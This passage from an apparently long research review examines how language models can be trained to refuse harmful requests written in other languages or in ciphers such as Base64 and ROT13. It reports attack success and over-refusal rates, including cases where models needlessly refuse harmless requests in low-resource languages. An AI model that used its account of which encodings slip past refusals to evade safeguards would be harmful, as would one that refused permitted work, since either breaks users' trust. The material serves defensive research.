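| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.5% / 17.0% |
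| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 31.8% / 45.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 3.2% / 7.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 7.7% / 12.8% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 4.6% / 6.1% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% | 5.3% / 7.5% |

Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave no harmful answers to the 200 English HarmBench requests but gave them to nearly one in seven translated requests, so testing only in English would have missed the problem. Llama was more vulnerable in English, and Qwen gave almost no harmful answers in either case, so a language gap is not inevitable in current models. Qwen also refused few harmless requests on HarmBench, unlike GPT-OSS.

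The English requests in this comparison are the originals, while the translated ones went through the templates, so some of the difference could come from the rewriting. Neuwinger and colleagues also put the English requests through the templates for three smaller models. Attacks still succeeded less often in English, so the rewriting alone does not explain the gap for these models. Attack success was 1.3% in English and 21.5% across languages for Olmo-3-7B, 9.9% and 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 5.5% and 10.3% for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland.

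### Training on the templates

In the first of two training stages, the models learned from example answers. Refusals made up 10.5% of the training signal, helpful answers to harmless requests from the safety data 16%, and general instructions the other 73.5%. The harmless requests included 25,000 very short ones, such as "Write..." or "Explain...". Without these, the safety data would have paired short requests almost entirely with refusals, and the models might have learned to refuse short requests.

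The second stage was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. For Apertus-8B, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs were answers to harmless requests, so this stage mostly taught it when not to refuse.

Each cell below gives the rate on the HarmBench requests before training, after the example answers, and after the preference pairs.

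| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% / 3.0% / 1.4% | 10.3% / 13.4% / 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% / 1.7% / 2.0% | 4.5% / 14.1% / 5.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% / 4.3% / 2.9% | 2.7% / 28.4% / 19.8% |

Post-training on translated refusals can work, including in low-resource languages. In Yoruba, for example, the attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 1.2% for Apertus and from 20.4% to 2.4% for Llama.

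Olmo's improvement came with a large increase in over-refusal, which rose tenfold after the first stage and was still 19.8% at the end. In English it barely changed, from 10.3% to 10.1%. The increase was in the other languages, and it was largest in some that Olmo probably handles less well, from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili and from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian. The training data included both languages, with harmless counterparts to the harmful requests. Olmo does not refuse everything in Swahili, but it has moved some way towards treating an unusual language as a reason to refuse.

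Part of this increase may be milder than it looks. When Neuwinger and colleagues had another model recheck a sample of answers from Apertus and Llama, most of the over-refusal added by the first stage was partial or hedged answers. They did not run this check on Olmo.

Olmo became less safe in Amharic after training on data that included Amharic refusals. Before the training, attacks in Amharic succeeded only 5.8% of the time, compared with 35.0% in Slovak. Afterward, the Amharic attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that Olmo could hardly read or write Amharic at first, and that the training improved its comprehension more than it raised its refusal rate. This is an inference, because Neuwinger and colleagues did not measure comprehension, but the training would have been unlikely to make Olmo less safe if it had already understood Amharic.

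General ability also fell. Llama's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, dropped from 84.0% to 68.5%, and Olmo's from 83.0% to 76.2%. The refusals may not have caused this. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained base models on the safety data without the general instructions, the score rose from 75.4% to 80.8% for Olmo and stayed at about 56% for Llama, though it fell from 49.9% to 44.7% for Apertus. They suspect the general instructions were of lower quality than those the models' developers had used.

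### Languages left out of the training data

The training data covered 43 languages besides English, and the HarmBench test covered another 16. Comparing the two groups shows whether a model learned to refuse language by language. Attack success changed as follows over both stages of training:

| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 left-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
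| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

The left-out languages improved almost as much as the trained ones. On the local versions, the average for the left-out languages fell from 13.7% to 0.1% for Apertus and from 10.5% to 1.3% for Llama.

Many of the 16 languages left out of training have a close relative in the training data, which makes the test easier. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, and Galician to Portuguese. But Basque has no known relatives, and its rate still fell from 13.7% to 1.7% for Apertus and from 29.2% to 1.5% for Llama. Georgian, which has its own script and no relatives among the trained languages, fell from 13.7% to 1.3% for Apertus and from 21.3% to 2.2% for Llama.

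The transfer was weakest in two African languages. For Apertus, attack success fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Without those two, its average for languages not in the training data is 1.4%, close to the 1.1% for trained ones. An average over 16 languages can therefore look low even if the training hardly worked in one of them. The lack of a related language in the training data can't fully explain the weak transfer, because Zulu is related to Swahili, which was included.

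The models applied what they had learned to languages outside the training data, but were sometimes too cautious there. Olmo's over-refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 28.7% in Icelandic and from 4.4% to 27.1% in Irish, and Llama's rose from 0.8% to 10.7% in Basque.

This is the best evidence so far that refusals can carry over to an unseen language, but it has two limitations. All the models in this comparison started from models already trained as assistants, so they could already refuse and may have had some earlier safety training in the left-out languages. And no model was trained on the same number of examples in English alone, so we can't tell whether the variety of languages produced the transfer or whether more English refusals would have worked as well.

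### English alone or many languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, compared English with mixtures of languages. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages. They had a model write harmful requests directly in each language instead of translating them, and kept a request only if two safety classifiers agreed that it was unsafe. Each request comes with a refusal and a harmful answer for preference training.

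They started with versions of Llama 3.1 that complied with most requests because other people had removed the refusal direction. They then trained these models on different sets of languages. The last four columns give attack success, averaged over six high-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six that they call low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). Each of the languages they call low-resource has far more text than Hausa or Kamba.

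| Training languages | Examples | 8B, high | 8B, low | 70B, high | 70B, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

The balanced data in all 12 languages gave the lowest attack success for the 70B model but not for the smaller one, although Krasnodębska and colleagues write that it did for both. For the smaller model, the balanced data was the worst of the four on average, and English alone did better with a twelfth of the examples. Their conclusion that English training is insufficient therefore rests on the 70B model, where attack success in the low-resource group was 9.1% after English training and 0.8% after training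 in all 12 languages. The 12-language data also had many more examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

The smaller model did well with English-only training, but it often stopped answering in the language of the request, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English to someone who wrote in Slovak counts as safe, but that person may not understand the explanation or any alternative it offers.

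Training on refusals in each tested set of languages also lowered attack success in languages outside the set. With no English in the training data, attack success in English still fell from 74.7% to 2.5% for the 8B model and from 81.1% to 2.4% for the 70B model. The size of the effect depended on the training language. When the 8B model trained on one language at a time, English refusals lowered attack success in Latvian to 6.2%, while Latvian refusals lowered it in English only to 35.0%. If pretraining behaves similarly, refusals in a few well-represented languages might protect a low-resource language more than refusals in that language would protect them.

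These models may have relearned refusal unusually easily. Removing one direction from a model leaves most of its earlier safety training in place, presumably including much of what it learned about harm. A few thousand examples might be enough to link that learning to refusals again. A base model in the middle of pretraining has no comparable safety training to draw on.

RefusEU contains no harmless requests, and refusing is always the preferred choice. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public model trained on RefusEU, MultiJail attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time in English and on average across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which are far from any language in the dataset. The training may have transferred unusually well to these languages, or it may have taught the model to refuse requests in general. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested knowledge and fluency after training, but those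 tests wouldn't show how often a model refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

### Using the refusals a model already has

A model that refuses reliably in English can supply its own training signal for other languages. In the self-distillation method of Qin and colleagues, one copy of the model is the teacher and another is the student. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher receives the same request with its English version and an instruction to reason in English, then answer in Bengali. Training brings the student's next-token predictions closer to the teacher's, so nobody has to write refusals in Bengali.

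Most tokens in a refusal are unimportant, so the method gives each one a weight:

weight = (teacher's confidence) × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's top choice)

The teacher's confidence is close to 1 when a single token stands out and close to 0 when many are about equally likely. Suppose it is 0.9 at the point where a refusal begins, and the student gives the teacher's choice a probability of 0.2. The weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. At a later token where the teacher's confidence is also 0.9 but the student gives the teacher's choice a probability of 0.95, the weight is 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on tokens where the teacher's confidence is high and the student gives the teacher's choice a low probability.

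Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested in those languages and six others. With one version of self-distillation, the success rate of MultiJail attacks on Llama-3-8B fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili, from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese and from 17.5% to 1.3% in Korean, none of which were in the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on written refusals in the same four training languages left the Swahili rate at 50.8%. It also cut the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.2% to 17.7%, while self-distillation left the score unchanged.

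Qwen-3-8B shows the limit of this approach. Its combined rate of unsafe and invalid answers in Swahili fell from 94.9% before training to 63.8% after the more successful version of the method. Only 6.7 of those 63.8 points were unsafe answers, and the other 57.1 were invalid. The model had apparently learned to reason safely in English but often still couldn't write a usable reply in Swahili. Training on more ordinary Swahili text might fix that problem, but adding more refusals won't.

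When a ready-made refusal replaced the teacher's English reasoning, Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate was 11.6% instead of 2.0%, and its knowledge score fell sharply to 18.6%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a shortcut. This is a reason to be careful with stock refusals in any training data, although a document in a pretraining corpus differs from a teacher that already has the answer.

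The method needs a model that already refuses well in English, so a developer can't use it on an untrained model. An existing assistant could act as the teacher by writing refusals in many languages for a new model's training corpus. The new model would then learn from the text without the token-by-token comparison, and nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, also relied on existing refusals, but trained under 1% of the model's parameters. They looked for neurons that contribute to refusals and are unimportant for ordinary answers, linked those that work together across layers, and trained only the parameters attached to the links. The training data consisted of English harmful requests with safe replies, and translations of both.

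To test transfer, the researchers trained Gemma-2-9B with one language left out at a time. The table shows attack success on MultiJail in the language left out.

| Language left out | Before training | After training on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Korean | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| Afrikaans | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Hungarian | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| Nepali | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Every language improved, though Bengali and Afrikaans improved much less than Korean and Nepali. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because Miao and colleagues elsewhere give 20.3% for the same model in Bengali before any training. The choice of parameters mattered more for some models than for others. For Gemma, training the chosen parameters lowered the average on MultiJail from 10.9% to 2.5%, while training an equally small random set lowered it only to 9.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the random set produced most of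 the reduction, lowering the average from 31.9% to 9.0%, compared with 5.0% for the chosen set.

### Noisy translation and local harms

A bad translation can teach a model to over-refuse in the target language. For example, if a translator turns "hide my brother's boots" into "store my brother's boots", the training example now shows a refusal of a harmless request. Translated refusals may also teach a model to associate clumsy wording with harm, particularly in a language where native writers produced most of the other text. Including harmless requests translated by the same translator should help, since clumsy wording then no longer predicts a refusal.

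Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, tried to make training less sensitive to such noise. They measured how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one in each language:

reward gap = (average log-probability per token of the safe answer) − (the same for the unsafe answer)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 1.58 in English, which means a typical token of the safe answer was almost five times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one (e^1.58 ≈ 4.9). In Bengali the gap was 0.04, a ratio of 1.04, so the two were almost equally probable. Ordinary preference training widens the gap as far as the translated pairs allow. Reward-gap optimization instead trains the model until its gap in Bengali matches its gap for the same pair in English, and it penalizes changes to how the model represents English.

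The training data had only 100 preference pairs in each of seven languages. With reward-gap optimization, Llama's attack success rate in Swahili on MultiJail fell from 37.8% to 10.8%. With the same 700 pairs, the rate was 39.4% after fine-tuning on the safe answers and 37.1% after direct preference optimization. When Zhao and colleagues tried three translation models of different quality, results from the ordinary methods varied a lot, while reward-gap optimization did best with all three. Adding more pairs brought diminishing returns, and too many made some of the other methods worse.

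Scoring may account for some of this improvement. Zhao and colleagues counted every answer except a meaningful refusal as a successful attack. Neuwinger and colleagues retested a public model trained with this method and counted only unsafe answers. Its attack success rate on MultiJail averaged 3.9%, compared with 3.3% for the original Llama. Even in English, the original model scored 14.6% in one study and 1.6% in the other. The method may have taught Llama to refuse requests that it previously answered harmlessly or irrelevantly, which could still be useful but is a smaller achievement than preventing harmful answers.

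Even a perfectly translated dataset would miss harmful requests that depend on a local slur, extremist group or historical atrocity nobody would mention in English. The local versions in MSafeTemp address this gap. As attacks, they succeeded less often than plain translations against most of the larger models, but more often against Apertus-8B on HarmBench.

With the wording held fixed, local and general fillers elicited unsafe answers about equally often, but often to different requests. Only 40% to 45% of the harmful behaviours elicited by at least one kind of filler were elicited by both. Neuwinger and colleagues take this as evidence that local versions expose failures that translation misses. Some of the difference would probably also appear between two sets of general fillers, because most unsafe answers came from templates that worked with only some fillers. Testing one filler per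 template missed about half of the vulnerable templates. The result is at least a good reason to use several fillers for each template, including some local ones.

The harm labels also need separate checking. Each version of a request keeps the label of its English original, but a local slur can be much more serious than the general insult it replaces, so a refusal written for the original might give the wrong reason. This matters more for pretraining data than for a test set, because the model is supposed to learn the reason as well as the refusal.

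### Starting from a base model

Neuwinger and colleagues applied the same safety training to three versions of Apertus-8B: the base model, a version its developers had trained on example answers, and the finished assistant. This comparison is a limited test of whether showing a model the refusals earlier helps. The table gives results on the HarmBench requests after both stages.

| Starting point | Attack success | Over-refusal |
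|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| After the developers' example answers | 1.3% | 4.9% |
| Finished assistant | 1.4% | 6.3% |

The starting point made almost no difference to attack success, which was 0.5% on the WildGuardMix requests in all three cases. The base model ended up over-refusing slightly more than the others.

None of these models was trained on the refusals during pretraining. Their refusal training taught them to predict only the assistant's replies, whereas pretraining normally teaches a model to predict the whole document, including the harmful request. Pretraining on these examples would therefore give a model practice in both writing and refusing harmful requests in 60 languages. It would also give the model practice in reading those languages, which might help with languages such as Amharic or Zulu, where refusal training worked less well.

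If post-training alone brings attack success down to 1.5% across 60 languages, adding refusals to pretraining could lower it by at most 1.5 points on the same test. Any larger benefit would have to appear elsewhere, such as in how well refusals in each language survive later fine-tuning on harmless data, which is where the English refusals in SafeLM's pretraining made a difference.

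## Making refusals to encoded requests, and the evidence that they generalize

A refusal in another language is ordinary text in that language, so the main difficulty is producing good ones. For encoded requests, the developer must also decide whether to refuse in the code (Base64, for example) or in plain English, and whether the refusal should state what the request means. The developer then has to choose which of a practically unlimited number of ciphers to include and how many harmless encoded requests the corpus should answer. No known study has compared these options in pretraining, so the arguments for each come from post-training experiments, tests of finished models and general facts about how models learn.

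### Which encodings to include

Training a model on refusals in a cipher it can't read teaches it to refuse harmless requests in that cipher as well as harmful ones. Suppose a corpus contains 900 refused requests and 100 answered ones in such a cipher. The model can't tell them apart, so its best prediction for any request is a 90% chance of refusal. Base64 refusals are therefore unsuitable for models like the ones Zhang and colleagues tested, which couldn't read Base64, unless the corpus also teaches the encoding.

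A developer can also skip ciphers that are too hard for the model to misuse. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) introduced CIFR, a benchmark built from models that the researchers fine-tuned to answer harmful requests in cipher, as an attacker might. They dropped a simple version of RSA and one other cipher because the model couldn't write encrypted harmful answers even after fine-tuning. A more capable model could succeed, so the developer needs to recheck which ciphers to skip for each new model.

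Among the encodings a model can read, variety probably matters more than number. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama's harm gap was zero for lookalike characters and 18 points for mathematical bold letters, although both replace ordinary letters with similar-looking ones. If results differ between two encodings this similar, refusals in 25 letter shifts are unlikely to be good evidence of how a model will respond to Base64. A better set would include several families, such as byte encodings (Base64, hexadecimal), letter substitutions (ROT13), lookalike characters, altered spelling (leetspeak) and rearrangements (reversed text).

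Common encodings have the advantage that people use them and models can read them. Documents could also use invented ciphers, since newer models can learn a cipher from the prompt. A document could begin by explaining a random rearrangement of the alphabet and continue with a request written in it. If each document used a new rearrangement, the model couldn't learn a separate refusal habit for each cipher and would have to work out what the request meant. Nobody seems to have tried this. Such training would also give the model a lot of practice at reading unfamiliar ciphers, which is a real drawback if the refusals don't carry over.

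### Plain or encoded replies

The table shows four ways to refuse a harmful request written in ROT13, with placeholders for anything harmful.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain refusal | I can't help with that, because someone could get hurt. |
| Plain refusal that names the subject | This is a ROT13 request about [subject]. I can't help with it, because [reason]. |
| Full decoding, then a plain refusal | The message reads "[harmful request]". I can't help with it, because [reason]. |
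| Refusal in the same cipher | V pna'g uryc jvgu gung. |

Most replies should probably be in plain text, since someone who encoded an English request can read English. Plain replies are also easier for the developer to monitor and take fewer tokens.

A corpus with only plain refusals, though, would give a model little basis for refusing in code. A model learns to continue text in the form it is already in, so after a ROT13 request that asks for a ROT13 answer, the most likely continuation is more ROT13, and the model would have seen no refusals in that form. Rivasseau's finding that newer models' refusals weaken when the models use a cipher fits this account but doesn't prove it. Including a minority of encoded refusals would be a sensible precaution.

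### Stating the decoded meaning

A model does only a limited amount of computation for each token. If it can't decode a whole request within that limit, it may still be able to write out the decoded text a piece at a time. Its context then contains the request in plain English, where its ordinary refusals apply. A corpus that shows requests being decoded this way may need fewer refusals in each encoding, because the model can reuse the ones it learned in English.

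An example in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) follows this pattern. OpenAI had trained its o1 model to reason about safety rules before answering. Given a harmful request in ROT13, o1 decoded it in its hidden reasoning, checked it against the rules and refused in one plain sentence that didn't repeat the request. A pretraining document has no hidden part, so the decoding would have to appear in the reply or in a note before it.

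Maskey and colleagues argue that a system that detects a harmful encoded request should warn the model to answer carefully instead of refusing to decode it. But some encoded text is itself a set of harmful instructions, and a corpus that always decodes first would teach the model to decode those too. The corpus should therefore include some replies that decline before finishing the decoding.

Restating the request also makes answers harder to score. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) reports that models that take both images and text often repeat or transcribe an encoded request without answering it. The usual scoring instructions can count a repeated harmful request as a harmful answer, which inflates attack success, and a repeated harmless question as a helpful answer, which hides over-refusal. If a model has learned to decode requests before refusing them, its evaluators need an explicit rule for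 scoring replies that only restate the request.

Naming only the subject avoids most of these problems, but it gives the model less help with decoding. Full decoding seems worthwhile for ciphers that the model has to decode letter by letter, but unnecessary for those it can read directly.

### How many harmless encoded requests to answer

If every encoded request in the corpus ends in a refusal, the model can predict the refusal perfectly without reading the request. Harmless requests with helpful answers remove this shortcut. Information theory gives a rough measure of how much the model gains by reading. If a share p of the encoded requests end in refusal, a model that sees only the form is uncertain about the outcome by

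H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per document.

This is also the most the model can reduce its prediction loss by reading the request before predicting whether a refusal follows. The limit is zero when all requests end in refusal, 0.47 bits when 90% do, and 1 bit, the maximum, when half do.

An even split may not be best, because a model that fails to read a request will refuse at the average rate, which is half the time. With one refusal for every four helpful answers, H is still 0.72 bits, but that fallback rate drops to 20%. The helpful answers also train the model to read requests, since their content depends on the question. This calculation ignores everything else a model learns from, so it suggests only a range to try. Neuwinger and colleagues' training data for languages had about two refusals for every three helpful answers to harmless safety prompts, and Olmo's over-refusal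 still rose sharply.

There is some evidence that training on harmless examples reduces false alarms. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector of harmful requests that wrongly flagged 78% of harmless but provocative prompts when they came in a jailbreak template. Adding harmless prompts in the template to the detector's training data eliminated these false alarms, and the detector still caught every harmful prompt with or without the template. But this experiment tested a detector rather than a model that refuses, and it used the same template in training and testing.

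Tülu 3's training data included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to reduce over-refusal. Between the first and last stages of post-training, refusals of harmless requests fell by 29 points in plain English, from 45% to 16%, and by a similar 31 points in lookalike characters, from 79% to 48%. Training that reduces over-refusal in plain English therefore seems to help with encoded text as well. But the final model refused harmless requests three times as often when they were encoded, which is a reason to add encoded examples too.

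The corpus should also contain harmless requests in ordinary English, placed inside the kind of template used to introduce encoded text. The template alone raised the final Tülu model's refusals of harmless requests from 16% to 46%, and changing the characters as well raised them only to 50%. For Mistral, the template alone raised refusals from 1% to 12%, and changing the characters as well raised them to 64%. A corpus that varied only the characters would therefore leave most of Tülu's added refusals in place.

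Developers can't rely on the standard over-refusal tests to reveal whether a model refuses harmless encoded requests. Zhang and colleagues searched the papers that introduced two widely used tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, and found no mention of encodings, ciphers or Base64.

### When refusal data teach decoding

Encoded refusals can teach a model to read an encoding as well as to refuse in it, and the harmless controls also help it learn to read the encoding. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that teaching a model a cipher through harmless examples alone can slightly increase its harmful answers to requests in that cipher. Comparing a model trained on both kinds of document with one trained on neither therefore doesn't separate changes in comprehension (C) from changes in how often the model refuses requests it understands (R).

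A third model, trained on the harmless encoded requests without the refusals, would separate the two effects. The numbers here are invented.

| Added to the corpus | C | R | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Harmless encoded requests with answers | 0.7 | 0.5 | 35% |
| The same, plus encoded refusals | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8% |

The refusals seem to have achieved almost nothing compared with the first model, but they cut attack success by 27 points compared with the second. C also rose from 0.7 to 0.8, which shows that the model learned some decoding from the refusals beyond what it had learned from the harmless requests. To be sure that this came from the refusals and not just from more encoded text, the second model should get extra harmless documents to match the number of tokens.

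If the next model will learn the encoding from ordinary web text anyway, the second row is the realistic comparison, and the refusals are valuable. If the encoding is so rare that no model would learn it without help, teaching it creates the risk that the refusals are meant to reduce, and the developer might do better to leave the encoding out of the training data.

### The cost in tokens

Encoded text takes more tokens than plain text. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by merging strings of characters that occur often in their training text, so a common English word usually becomes one token. Encoded words are rare, so the tokenizer splits them into short fragments. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) reports that, with GPT-4o's tokenizer, a 613-character passage took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after a letter shift of 3, 2.3 times as many.

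The 600 million tokens in the earlier budget, 0.1% of SafeLM's pretraining, would hold three million English dialogues of 200 tokens each. Suppose that 50 of those tokens are the request and 150 are the reply. At 2.3 times the length, an encoded request takes about 115 tokens:

| Dialogue | Tokens | Dialogues in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, plain reply | 200 | 3.0 million |
| Encoded request, plain reply | 265 | 2.3 million |
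| Encoded request, decoded in full, plain reply | 315 | 1.9 million |
| Encoded request, encoded reply | 459 | 1.3 million |

Other encodings can take far more tokens. Maskey and colleagues report that the Bacon cipher takes 7.93 times as many. At that rate, an encoded request with a plain reply would take about 547 tokens, and the budget would hold 1.1 million dialogues, which is still a large number. The extra tokens are a good reason to keep most replies plain, but they hardly justify leaving out an encoding that the model reads and people use.

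### Filtering encoded requests instead

A developer could put a filter in front of the model instead of training it to refuse encoded requests. The case for a filter is strong for public encodings, because a short program can decode Base64 exactly, or try all 25 letter shifts, and pass the results to a classifier that already recognizes harmful English. This takes very little compute, requires no retraining and works the same way every time, whereas nobody can guarantee that a model trained on refusals will behave consistently.

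The usual objection to filters is that they have to recognize the encoding first. A program written to decode Base64 won't decode a cipher its author didn't anticipate, and Maskey and colleagues found that a safety classifier that checked only GPT-4o's encoded input made almost no difference.

Zychlinski and Kainan's method partly answers this objection, because it can flag encoded text without identifying the encoding. They divide the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens, and count the prompt as obfuscated if the result is below a threshold, which is 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokenizer. The English passage has 4.8 characters per token (613/128), and the shifted one has 2.1 (613/294). To test the method, they took about 20,000 English prompts and rewrote each in five ways (binary, Base64, a letter shift, reversed text and leetspeak). With four tokenizers, it separated plain from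 obfuscated prompts with more than 99% accuracy over the whole dataset. They report that it can also detect encoded prompts only about three tokens long, but they give no accuracy figure for that length.

Even an accurate filter can produce many false alarms when encoded prompts are rare. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is encoded and the filter misclassifies 0.4% of encoded prompts and 0.4% of ordinary ones. Out of a million prompts, it would correctly flag 996 and wrongly flag 3,996, so four out of five flagged prompts would be ordinary text.

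The filter also mistakes Chinese and Arabic text for obfuscated text, because both have few characters per token. To correct this, Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer, from the older and mostly English GPT-2, which splits each character of such scripts into several tokens. For example, it splits a three-character Chinese greeting into six fragments. Decoded one at a time, these produce at least six characters, twice the length of the original, whereas the lengths match for text in the Latin alphabet. This check identifies unfamiliar scripts, but it wouldn't help with Swahili or Yoruba, which use Latin letters and which tokenizers also tend to split into short pieces. The filter might therefore still block people for writing in those languages, which is the kind of over-refusal developers hope to avoid.

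The count of characters per token measures how unusual a text looks, not whether it is harmful. It would flag a programmer's harmless Base64 string and miss a harmful request hidden inside ordinary-looking sentences, as some ciphers in the CIFR benchmark do. It may be most useful for triggering the warning that Maskey and colleagues propose, in which a flagged prompt goes to the model with an instruction to decode it and judge its meaning before answering. That only works if the model can do both, so the warning can supplement refusal training but not replace it. A filter also doesn't help once people can download the model and run it without one.

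Zychlinski and Kainan suggest using the same method to clean training data. A developer who also adds encoded refusals would have to filter the data first, or the filter would remove them.

### Ordinary refusals and safety reasoning

To test whether refusals carry over to new encodings, an experimenter would train a model to refuse in some encodings and measure its refusals in others. Most of the available evidence comes from related experiments rather than this one.

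In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked why ordinary refusal training fails on unfamiliar attacks. They started from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1, which had no earlier post-training. The larger of their two training sets contained 5,000 harmful requests with direct refusals and 30,000 harmless requests with helpful answers. They tested the models on plain harmful requests and on several kinds of attack, including one called SelfCipher.

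Wang and colleagues also sampled many answers to each request and counted an attack as a failure if a safety classifier judged at least one of them safe. The table gives attack success for SelfCipher. The last column is based on 64 answers per request, or 128 for the larger refusal-trained model.

| Model and training | One answer | Best of 8 | Best of 64 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, refusals | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% |
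| 70B, refusals | 94.5% | 71.0% | 35.0% |
| 8B, safety reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 70B, safety reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The refusal-trained models answered only 3.5% and 1.5% of the plain harmful requests, so their training had worked on familiar inputs. More data of the same kind did little to protect against SelfCipher. Increasing the refusals from 800 to 5,000 and adding more harmless requests raised the attack success rate from 50% to 58% for the smaller model and lowered it from 96.5% to 94.5% for the larger one.

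Wang and colleagues explain this with an informal bound from the theory of how learning transfers between settings:

error on new inputs ≤ error on training inputs + distance between the two kinds of input + a constant

The distance is measured between the model's internal representations. Training on more refusals of plain requests reduces the first term, but the second term, the distance, stays large if the model represents the attacks differently from the plain requests. In the refusal-trained model, the representations of attacks were mixed in with those of harmless requests. Training on refusals in many encodings would have to bring the representation of a harmful request in Base64 closer to that of the same request in English.

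Wang and colleagues probably overstated their sampling results when they concluded that the models had enough knowledge of safety but failed to use it. If a model refused each request at random 10% of the time, the chance that all 64 answers would be unsafe is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%, so its best-of-64 score would look excellent even though it complied 90% of the time. A low score therefore shows that the model can refuse, but not that it knows which requests to refuse. To test this, they could have sampled 64 answers to each of a set of harmless requests in the same format and counted how often at least one was a refusal.

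In their own training method, a stronger model, usually GPT-4o, receives a harmful request along with guidelines for reasoning about it, and writes out its reasoning and a refusal. Two other models discard examples that ignore the guidelines or fail to refuse. The researchers then remove the guidelines from the remaining examples and train the new model on them, so that it learns to reason this way unprompted. SelfCipher's success rate fell to zero, although attacks that used persuasion in plain English still succeeded 44% and 38% of the time. The results depended heavily on the quality of the reasoning, and SelfCipher succeeded 26.5% of the time when a smaller reasoning model wrote the examples.

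The result is weaker evidence about encodings than the name SelfCipher suggests, because the attack leaves the request in ordinary English and only talks about a cipher. That makes it closer to role play, and to competing objectives, than to mismatched generalization. Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3 8B, which Wang and colleagues used as a baseline elsewhere in the study, already had a 0% attack success rate on SelfCipher, so the failure is specific to training on a small set of plain refusals and doesn't apply to refusal training in general. For the design of encoded data, the result still suggests that documents that reason through the request before declining will probably work better than ones that only apologize.

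### What OpenAI reported about unfamiliar forms

Deliberative alignment, the method behind the o1 example, also teaches a model to reason before it refuses. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then generated reasoning and answers with the relevant safety rules in the prompt, and trained the model on this output after removing the rules from the prompt. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a second model, given the rules, judged compliant.

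OpenAI reported "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in the training data. It also found that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests. However, its announcement doesn't list the encodings or languages that it left out of training, or include results for individual encodings. In the ROT13 example, the model could have applied a general rule to a new form or repeated what it had learned from other ROT13 requests. ROT13 would be a weak test of generalization in any case, because it is one of the most common ciphers on the web.

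In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi adds that the jailbreaks in these tests were designed to beat models that didn't reason about safety rules, so attacks aimed at the reasoning might work better. This matters less for simple encodings, because a model that decodes the request and consults its rules overcomes the only obstacle they present.

If deliberative alignment does extend to unfamiliar encodings, it weakens the case for putting refusals in pretraining, since all the deliberate safety training came after pretraining. This generalization would also require a model that can reason well, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model like SafeLM probably can't. However, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model. If that is right, changing what the base model learns could remove some failures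 that remain after deliberative alignment.

### Detecting harm in unseen ciphers

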